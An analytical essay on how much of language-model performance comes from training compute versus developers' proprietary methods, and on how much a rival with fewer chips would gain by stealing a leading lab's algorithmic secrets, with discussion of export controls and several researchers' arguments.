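Outsiders can't test a laboratory's secret methods, but they can compare its models with other companies' models. If one company regularly gets better scores from the same compute, it probably has methods, data or skills that the others lack. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) looked for such advantages in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They concluded that compute explains most of the performance of the best models, and that companies' own techniques matter much more for weaker models.

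### How the regression works

Mertens and colleagues measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten possible answers per question. They corrected each score for lucky guesses and converted it to log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. They then fitted

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀C + δ + ν + ε

where y is the corrected score and C is training compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. The effect of the release period is δ, with the two and a half years divided into three periods. The developer's effect is ν, and ε is the remainder, which they assign to the individual model.

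The slope β came out at 0.79. Ten times more compute therefore adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which is enough to raise a score from 50 to 69 per cent. The slope also converts the other effects into compute. Multiplying a model's compute by M adds β log₁₀M to its log-odds, so a developer effect of ν is worth

M = 10^(ν/β)

Microsoft's effect is 1.407. Dividing by 0.789 gives 1.78, and 10^1.78 is about 60, so a typical small developer would need about 60 times as much compute as Microsoft to reach the same score. The table compares each of the ten main developers with small developers outside the group.

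| Developer | Effect on log-odds | Standard error | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60 |
| 01.AI (a Chinese start-up) | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5 |
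| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 |

The estimates are least precise for some of the companies whose secrets a rival would most want. Given its standard error, OpenAI's multiple could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 550, and Anthropic's and xAI's are about as uncertain. Mertens and colleagues usually required more than three models per developer but made exceptions for these three companies.

A rival that stole a company's methods would gain only the difference between that company's efficiency and its own. On the central estimates, matching OpenAI's efficiency would improve Alibaba's by a factor of 1.5.

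### Progress that all developers shared

Models from the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, scored higher than first-period models with the same compute and developer. The difference is equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about a year and a half apart, so the gain is about 3.5-fold a year, close to the threefold a year that Ho and colleagues estimated from older models.

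However, the middle period has almost the same effect as the last one, so all of this shared progress came before July 2024. Zhang, Jin and colleagues found a similar standstill by another method in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). Using the public leaderboard that supplied most of the data for Mertens and colleagues, they estimated the score that only the top 2 per cent of models exceed at each level of compute. On MMLU-Pro, a curve fitted to one period's models also described the next period's well, but on difficult mathematics problems the newer models kept scoring above the old curve.

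Zhang and colleagues also found that models that have only been pretrained come close to the best attainable MMLU-Pro scores, but fall well short in mathematics and in following instructions. MMLU-Pro is therefore a poor measure of the value of secrets about the later stages of training. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on the mathematics problems, shared progress was worth a factor of 11 and companies' own techniques mattered somewhat more. Compute still accounted for about three-quarters of the best models' performance.

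### The best models and the smallest adequate ones

Mertens and colleagues made two comparisons with the fitted equation. The first tracks the highest MMLU-Pro score, which rose from 30.2 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 84.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The second tracks the smallest model from a major developer that scores at least 15 per cent. That was Google's Flan-UL2 in early 2023 and later Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which needed 50 times less compute. The table divides the change in log-odds among the four causes, in rounded figures.

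| Cause | Highest score | Smallest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two top models, which by itself would predict a larger improvement than the one observed. Mertens and colleagues also split up each model's score, attributing 77 per cent of Llama 2's performance and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's to compute. They summarise compute's share at the frontier as 80 to 90 per cent. These percentages depend on the amount of compute chosen as the zero point, so the changes in the table are a safer guide.

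For the modest score, shared progress and the developer's own techniques contributed about equally to the 50-fold saving. With small developers included, the saving was close to 8,000-fold.

A laboratory short of compute would work at this lower level. These results suggest that it couldn't reach the frontier by stealing methods, but it could reach capabilities that recently took far more compute than it has. Mertens and colleagues point out that such savings also reduce the compute needed for misuse, though not necessarily for misuse of the most advanced models.

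But the contrast comes largely from how they chose the models. The smallest model that reaches a given score is bound to be efficient, and when compute is growing 5,000-fold, the model with the highest score is likely to be very large. The equation gives each developer the same multiple at every size. Microsoft's advantage, for example, adds 1.4 to the log-odds of both large and small models. The result therefore doesn't show that proprietary techniques stop working in large training runs.

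The direct evidence on size is weak and mixed. Developers of larger models tended to have smaller compute multiples, but not to a statistically significant degree. Mertens and colleagues also fitted the equation separately to the larger and smaller halves of the 122 models from major developers. Between the first and last periods, the log-odds rose by 0.80 in the larger half and by 0.26 in the smaller half. Using each half's own slope, those gains are equivalent to 51-fold and 1.7-fold increases in compute. Using the common slope of 0.79, they are equivalent to 10-fold and 2-fold increases.

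Scale-dependent techniques would produce this pattern, but the gain in the smaller half is too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from the other half's gain. If newer methods helped large models more, the slope would also become steeper over time. It rose by about a quarter, but this change was also within the margin of error. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), researchers still need estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales to separate the effects of better methods and more compute.

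### Errors in the compute figures

The finding about the frontier depends on how much compute went into a few large models, which companies often keep secret. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from LifeArchitect.AI, a website by Alan D. Thompson, including about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40 per cent of the chips' top speed, that comes to 1 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 7 to 32 times less than the LifeArchitect.AI estimate. With these lower figures and the same slope, compute would explain 1.7 to 2.3 of the 2.5-point rise in log-odds. It would still be the largest cause but would no longer explain more than the whole rise.

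Using Thompson's parameter estimates also overstates the training compute of mixture-of-experts models, because the estimates cover total parameters and only the active ones count towards compute. Thompson's estimate of 3 trillion total parameters for xAI's Grok-3 was correct, as the company's head later confirmed.

This error affects the main check on the result. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the models that relied on Thompson's estimates, which left DeepSeek-V3 as the best model, with a score of 73.2 per cent. They put its compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches a count of all 671 billion parameters. Counting only the 37 billion active ones gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 18 times less. The log-odds rose by 1.8 between Llama 2 70B and V3. Compute explains about four-fifths of that rise with the study's figure, but only about a quarter with the corrected one.

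Most of V3's improvement over Llama 2 would then come from better methods and data. The correction also casts doubt on DeepSeek's last place in the table of developers, because it makes V3 look 18 times as efficient as the study assumed. So although larger models generally score better, the claim that methods contribute little at the frontier depends heavily on GPT-4.5.

### What a developer effect contains

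Mertens and colleagues define "secret sauce" broadly, as anything that regularly gives a company better results for its compute, including good datasets, larger models for training smaller ones, and skilled engineers. A thief could memorise some of this, but not a dataset or a model.

The two companies with the largest effects relied heavily on such resources. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by other models, and Epoch AI cites Phi as an example of how such text can reduce training compute. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the model behind the 50-fold saving, by cutting down a trained 15-billion-parameter model and distilling the original into the smaller version. The study's compute figure for Minitron corresponds to only about 100 billion tokens, so it leaves out the training of the larger model. A rival that knew Nvidia's method would still need a larger trained model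 to start from.

Data quality alone could explain much of some developer effects, since it contributed more than model recipes did in Patel and Han's small experiments. A company that chose unusually good training text would get a high multiple here even if its architecture and optimiser were ordinary.

The regression can also understate the contribution of know-how. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han argue that many model improvements were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable, for instance by keeping long training runs stable. When a company uses such a method to train a model ten times larger, the regression attributes the resulting gain to compute. Some of the 80 to 90 per cent therefore depends on methods without which the extra chips would have been of little use. Those methods would be very valuable to a competitor with as much compute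 as the leader, but less useful to a rival with too little compute for such large runs.

Whitfill's objection, that companies choose their compute after seeing how good their methods are, also applies here. A separate effect for each developer controls for lasting differences between companies, but not for a company saving its largest runs for its most promising designs, which would make compute look more productive than it is. Whitfill suggests experiments that assign methods or compute at random, but these would be hard to run with models on the scale of GPT-4.5.

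### Large differences within one company

Models from the same company also differ widely in efficiency. After allowing for compute, release period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. This gap is larger than the 26-fold gap between Microsoft and DeepSeek. On the mathematics problems, it was 186-fold.

If these differences reflect skill, even a company with excellent methods doesn't apply them reliably. A thief who stole its general practices might reproduce one of its weaker models. The complete recipe for a particular successful model, including its data and settings, would help the thief more.

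But much of the spread probably has other causes. A model specialised for programming may do badly on general exam questions, however well its developer trained it. Errors in estimated compute also show up as differences in efficiency, and the 18-fold error for DeepSeek-V3 is nearly half as large as the whole spread. Many of the models are also variants of one another, since 770 models on the leaderboard share 211 base models.

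The regression also gives each company a single average effect, even though a company's methods change over two and a half years. If OpenAI had made an important discovery in 2024, much of the benefit would appear in the remainder for its later models. The developer effects therefore identify companies with a lasting advantage better than they measure the value of those companies' newest secrets, which a thief would most want.

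### What happened after March 2025

The 809 models include no reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues left out ten, including OpenAI's o1, because the data did not include the compute such models use when answering. Adding them to the analysis made progress at the frontier appear less dependent on compute, although compute remained the largest factor.

GPT-5 then outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new methods for the later stages of training, which it estimates could reduce the pretraining compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. For example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training could match one that had used $200 million and $2 million. Epoch also notes that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less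 than three times its training compute.

For a while, new methods improved the best models more than a larger training run did. Epoch expected this to be temporary because OpenAI had not yet learned to apply the methods at GPT-4.5's scale, and spending on the later stages of training was growing too fast to stay a small part of the total. Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

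GPT-4.5 also shows how much the answer depends on the test. It improved about as much as scaling laws predicted, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but OpenAI discontinued it. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI news publication Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered it worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. If so, the study's most compute-intensive model, which had the highest MMLU-Pro score, lost to a competitor's better methods or data on a commercially important task.

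Mertens and colleagues suggest that the large savings below the frontier are connected to falling prices. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites declines of 9 to 900 times a year in the price of a fixed capability, but those declines also reflect better hardware, changes in pricing and extra training that makes models cheaper to run. After an adjustment for hardware, the part due to algorithms is close to the rate of improvement in pretraining. A thief who learned a leader's methods would therefore save much less than the fall in prices suggests.

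## How much of a tenfold compute gap a stolen technique closes

The Chinese companies most likely to gain from American methods have far fewer chips than their American rivals. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. OpenAI spent even more. A stolen technique's value to one of these Chinese companies depends on how well it works at the company's own scale and how soon the company can train a new model with it.

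### Chips in November 2026

Spending is only a rough guide to the chips a company can use. A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy a leading Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). The American government says that the Beijing company Moonshot AI bought systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips and also rented from foreign clouds (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). Analysts quoted in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought that Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026,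 *No Red Flags*).

Renting AI chips became harder for Chinese firms in November 2026. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia set its overseas partners a 51 per cent quota for non-Chinese customers, and that the black-market price of a rack of its B300 chips reached $2.8 million. A week later the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, issued an interim final rule against using remote access to get round the hardware restrictions (Haslam, 2026, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*).

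Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects the interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If notable models' training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the figure Gundlach and colleagues use, and methods improve threefold a year, effective compute at the frontier grows about twelvefold a year. With a 12-month interval, Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, and effective compute at the frontier would grow nearly twofold in those three extra months.

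### What theft removes and what it leaves

Suppose a leader has r times as much compute as a rival, and its secret methods multiply the value of compute by m at any scale. If the rival steals these methods, the leader's advantage falls from m × r to r. A tenfold gap in chips therefore remains tenfold, however good the methods are.

The stolen techniques can still help the rival more than the missing chips would. To make up for a tenfold compute shortage, m has to reach 10. That requires a lead in methods of about two years if methods improve threefold a year, or one year if they improve tenfold, which is Ho's current guess. If Whitfill's correction held in full, the lead would have to be twenty years.

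Stolen methods also take time to use. Epoch AI points out that even if a laboratory instantly understood a competitor's innovations, it would still have to train a new model, which might take three months. In that time the leader's methods would improve by a factor of 1.3 if they improve threefold a year, or 1.8 if they improve tenfold. A rival with a tenth of the chips would then be 13 to 18 times behind in compute and methods combined when its model was ready. If chip shortages leave a year between the rival's major training runs, it might have to wait most of a year to use a technique stolen just after a run begins. By then, at threefold a year, the leader could have a new advantage nearly as large as a year's worth of stolen progress.

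It is hard to establish how large m is today, but the speed at which rivals have caught up suggests a limit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-weight models have often matched proprietary ones in less than a year. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a rival one year behind trails by a factor of 12. A tenfold difference in chips accounts for nearly all of that, leaving a factor of only 1.2 for better methods. If methods improve tenfold a year, effective compute grows 41-fold, and the same difference in chips leaves a factor of about 4 for better methods.

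This estimate is crude. Spending on compute includes experiments and serving users, so two companies' training runs may differ by much more or less than their budgets do. Rivals also train on the leaders' outputs, which can reduce the compute they need several-fold and makes their own methods look better than they are. A lab that lost access to those outputs would gain more from stealing methods than its current lag suggests.

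### A secret that is worth more in larger runs

The calculation changes when m grows with compute, as it does for the transformer. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's gain over the LSTM rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the LSTM's compute increased a hundredfold, so the gain roughly halves with each tenfold cut in that compute.

A thief would be training transformers, however, and the transformer needed only about 27 times more compute for the same improvement in loss. Measured by the thief's own compute, the gain therefore falls by a factor of 2.5 for each tenfold cut, close to the 2.4 from the fitted curves. Those curves cross at about 9 × 10¹² FLOP, and above that point the formula for the gain simplifies to

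f(C) = (C/C₀)^0.39

where C is the thief's compute and C₀ is the crossing point. Each tenfold cut costs the thief nearly 60 per cent of the gain, slightly more than half.

The table assumes that the transformer's owner trains with 10²² FLOP and gets a gain of 3,200 times.

| Rival's compute | Rival's gain from theft | Share of the owner's gain | Share if the LSTM's compute is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
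| Same as the owner's | 3,200 | 100% | 100% |
| A tenth | 1,300 | 41% | 53% |
| A hundredth | 540 | 17% | 28% |
| A millionth | 15 | 0.5% | 2% |

Only the last row is close to the sizes the team trained. If the difference between the two exponents is 25 per cent larger or smaller, as in the team's sensitivity test, a rival with a tenth of the compute gets between 29 and 54 per cent of the owner's gain. This calculation changes the LSTM's exponent and keeps the transformer's fixed.

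The multipliers understate the small actor's gain. On the same curves, stealing the transformer cuts the reducible loss by 0.59 for the rival with a tenth of the compute and by 0.56 for the one with a millionth. Loss falls so quickly with compute in small runs that a 15-fold gain lowers it almost as much as a 1,300-fold gain does in a large run. But the theft closes only about a fifth of the gap in loss between the small actor's model and the owner's, compared with about three-quarters for the larger rival, and the small actor's model would still be too weak to be of much use.

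### Being behind and being small

A laboratory with less compute than the leader can still have enough to benefit from almost everything the leader knows. A technique may do nothing below a certain scale, so the laboratory needs enough absolute compute to gain anything from it. The share of the leader's gain it then gets depends on the ratio of its compute to the leader's.

The transformer starts to help at so little compute that this hardly matters. Other techniques may need much more compute before they help. The next table shows three hypothetical techniques with the same slope as the transformer but different starting points. A gain of 1 means the thief would do at least as well with its old method.

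| Technique starts to help at | Leader, 10²⁶ FLOP | Rival, 10²⁵ FLOP | Rival, 10²⁴ FLOP | Small actor, 10²⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 210 | 87 | 36 | 1 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 15 | 6 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A university group or criminal gang training with 10²⁰ FLOP would gain nothing from any of the three techniques, but for a company with a tenth of the leader's compute, the first would more than make up for the tenfold gap. Studies of small developers are therefore weak evidence about what DeepSeek or Moonshot would gain, since both are behind the leaders but train at scales where most published techniques already work well.

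The last row is the bad case for such a company, because a technique that has only just become useful to the leader would be useless to the company for now. If the company's training compute grew 4.1-fold a year, it would take about 20 months to reach the leader's present scale, where the gain is 2.4. The leader's newest scale-dependent secrets may therefore be the least useful to steal for immediate use.

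A small actor also doesn't always need a large model. Pilz and colleagues note that the protein predictor AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's compute. They worry that specialised biological tools of this size could help people develop weapons. An actor with too little compute to use the recipe for a leading chatbot could still do harm with a secret recipe for a narrow model.

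### Ho's test for catching up

In an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho asked whether laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up for the gap by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the outputs of their models. Ho also asked whether each approach helps laboratories with little compute much more than those with a lot.

Scarcity may encourage invention both by forcing a laboratory to look for savings and by keeping its training runs small, so that it risks less money when it tries an untested idea. A leader whose runs are many times larger loses many times more if the idea fails, so it may prefer a recipe it trusts. DeepSeek's compressed attention and its method of reinforcement learning are good examples of what its researchers can do.

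Ho nonetheless expects richer labs to invent faster, because they can run more experiments, benefit more from techniques whose gains grow with scale, and pay better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Google and OpenAI, both rich in compute, produced the modern transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. This suggests that compute helps, but those companies also had many more researchers and a head start, so their record doesn't isolate the effect of compute.

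Copying doesn't favour the side with less compute much either, because staff and methods move in both directions. Researchers gossip and change employers, and outsiders reconstruct methods from what companies publish. A company with more compute can copy one with less, especially if the one with less releases its models openly. Ho also doubts that economists who take such spillovers seriously would expect them to offset a tenfold difference in compute.

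Unlike the ordinary exchange of ideas, theft can be mainly one-way, because a thief can take the leader's secrets while the leader learns nothing new in return. Ho's test is also stricter than a security officer's would be, since a stolen technique that helped both sides equally would fail it but still give the rival a better model.

Ho concludes that laboratories with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change that. Of the three approaches, training on outputs looked the most helpful. A thief could also use the compute it saves on experiments for training, which would narrow the gap in training compute even if every stolen technique were scale-invariant.

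The gap may not stay tenfold. Ho guessed, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese laboratories had not changed much by early 2026, although the gap in training compute had grown somewhat. Ho thought the overall gap was unlikely to narrow much in the following two or three years, as American companies built data centres with millions of chips and Chinese chip production remained behind. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said that the gap between the two countries' AI may be widening. The longer term is hard to predict because of smuggling, compute rental and Chinese chipmaking, and the rule on remote access has since made renting harder.

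### Whether a lasting gap matters

A rival that continues to have only a tenth of the chips may still get what it wants, because the access effect, which brings a given capability within reach of poorer developers, can be very fast. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Pilz and colleagues. The performance effect keeps the largest investors ahead only as long as better performance is still possible and useful.

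Some tasks have a performance ceiling, and near it the performance effect weakens and smaller actors catch up. For example, programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, and another tenfold increase in compute would make no practical difference. But in trading, law and other direct contests, a slight advantage can win most of the rewards. A rival that stole the leader's methods but remained somewhat weaker would nearly reach a fixed standard, though it might gain little in a contest with the leader.

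Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will shrink even very large advantages. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at the same level and increases its spending 3.6-fold every year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. The difference in loss between them is

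A(3.9^t × C₀)^−0.155 − A(14^t × C₀)^−0.155

where t is the number of years, C₀ is now the compute they both start with, and A is a constant. The larger developer's lead in loss peaks after about 3.3 years, when it is using around 70 times as much compute. After that the lead shrinks although the ratio of compute keeps growing.

The same effect appears in the corrected Chinchilla formula when the compute gap stays tenfold. If the leader has 10²² FLOP and the rival has 10²¹, their losses differ by 0.17. At 10²⁶ and 10²⁵, they differ by only 0.03. A stolen technique that multiplied both sides' effective compute by the same factor would therefore bring their losses closer together, even though the ratio of their compute stayed at ten.

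This argument assumes that the smaller developer gets every improvement in methods. Secrecy is meant to prevent that, but theft would make it possible. The timing also depends on how fast methods improve. If they improved by only 12 per cent a year, the leader's advantage would peak after about seven years instead of 3.3. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether their result holds for models trained by reinforcement learning or on text written by models, where developers keep changing what the model learns.

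A small difference in loss may also mean a large difference in usefulness. Fogelson and colleagues, who include the three researchers behind the earlier argument, show that whether the two developers' scores converge depends on the measure. If the measure has an upper limit, the scores eventually converge because both approach that limit. If it has no limit, they converge only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

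The length of task that a model can finish has no obvious limit. If each step fails with a small probability ε, and steps are independent, the number of steps that a model can complete with a probability of one half is about

n = 0.69/ε

If the error rate falls as a power of compute with an exponent of 0.155, ten times more compute divides it by 1.4. A rival that gets 99 per cent of steps right can then finish 69-step tasks half the time, while a leader with ten times the compute gets 99.3 per cent right and can finish 99-step tasks half the time. If both cut their error rates tenfold, the gap between them shrinks from 0.3 to 0.03 percentage points per step, but the gap in the length of task they can finish grows from 30 steps to nearly 300.

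The figure of 1.4 is only an illustration, because real tasks aren't chains of independent steps. But it shows why the same stolen technique can look decisive on a school exam and inadequate for long projects. Fogelson and colleagues similarly conclude that export controls delay a rival when a capability matters mainly once a model crosses a threshold, such as reliably reproducing a known software vulnerability, but can maintain a lead when more capability always brings more advantage.

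### If a rival steals everything

In *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that if very powerful AI arrives soon, American companies' security will be inadequate and China will probably steal both their models and their algorithmic secrets. He expects the United States would steal from a Chinese company if that company led and kept its models private. He concludes that the two sides would then be roughly equal except in compute and perhaps in how well they used their AI systems.

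In the notation above, Greenblatt expects m to fall to about 1. If a rival with a tenth of the chips stole the weights too, it would run the same model, but with about a tenth as many copies or with slower ones. A rival that stole only the recipe would have a weaker model in addition to fewer or slower copies.

Greenblatt still expects some delay. Companies with strong engineers would need less time to adapt what they stole, which is one reason he thinks DeepSeek's success matters. He also expects security to improve as AI becomes more capable. He thinks models that speed up AI research tenfold would be easy to steal, models better than top human experts would probably be stolen, and very superhuman models probably would not.

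Greenblatt concludes that export controls are especially important, and that they must cover the chips that run models as well as those that train them. He thinks the likelihood of theft strengthens the case for controls, because chips are the advantage that remains when neither side can keep a secret. This is a forecast about security, and he gives no measurements to support it.

### Aschenbrenner's comparison

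Aschenbrenner compared the value of the leaders' secrets with the threefold rise in costs that he attributed to export controls. The comparison is sound if a technique yields the same gain at every level of compute, because a rival would then gain more from stealing a tenfold improvement than from escaping a threefold cost increase.

If the gain from a technique shrinks at smaller scales as the transformer's does, one worth 10 times more compute to the leader is worth 4 times more to a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute, and 1.7 times more to a rival with a hundredth. For a technique worth 100 times more compute to the leader, those gains are 41 and 17 times. The larger rival's fourfold gain would slightly more than offset a threefold compute gap, but it falls well short of offsetting a tenfold one. To gain as much from theft as from ten times the chips, that rival would have to steal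 techniques worth 24 times more compute to the leader, which is nearly three years of progress at threefold a year.

Epoch's tenfold gap measures spending, so part of it comes from the American companies' larger revenue and investment and would exist without export controls. It therefore can't simply replace Aschenbrenner's threefold estimate. But his estimate dates from 2024, when Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad more freely than they can now.

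A scale-dependent technique and chips each make the other more valuable, but he also weighs secrets against chips as if a rival needed one or the other. On the fitted curves, tenfold more chips multiply effective compute by 10 for a laboratory that trains LSTMs and by 24 for one that has stolen the transformer, measured in the compute an LSTM would need. Stealing such a technique would therefore increase the harm that a chip shortage does to the thief.

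His stronger claim is about wholly new methods that no number of chips could replace, and his example was the limited supply of text. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a developer that trains on 15 trillion tokens, using each once, can't get its loss below a certain level. A developer with unlimited text could reach that level with about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. More chips can't take the first developer any lower without a method that gets around the shortage.

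But a rival with less compute needs less text. A leader training with 10²⁶ FLOP would have just run out of those 15 trillion tokens, while a rival training with 10²⁵ would need only about a third of them. A secret that solved the leader's text shortage would barely help the rival until its training runs grew about eightfold. Repeating text a few times would postpone the shortage for both.

Reasoning models support Aschenbrenner's argument much better, because stealing that method early would have been very useful even to a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute. If a new method works only at the leader's scale, a rival whose compute grows fourfold a year would have a year or more to learn it without stealing it before it had enough compute to use it, and the idea behind o1 spread within months.
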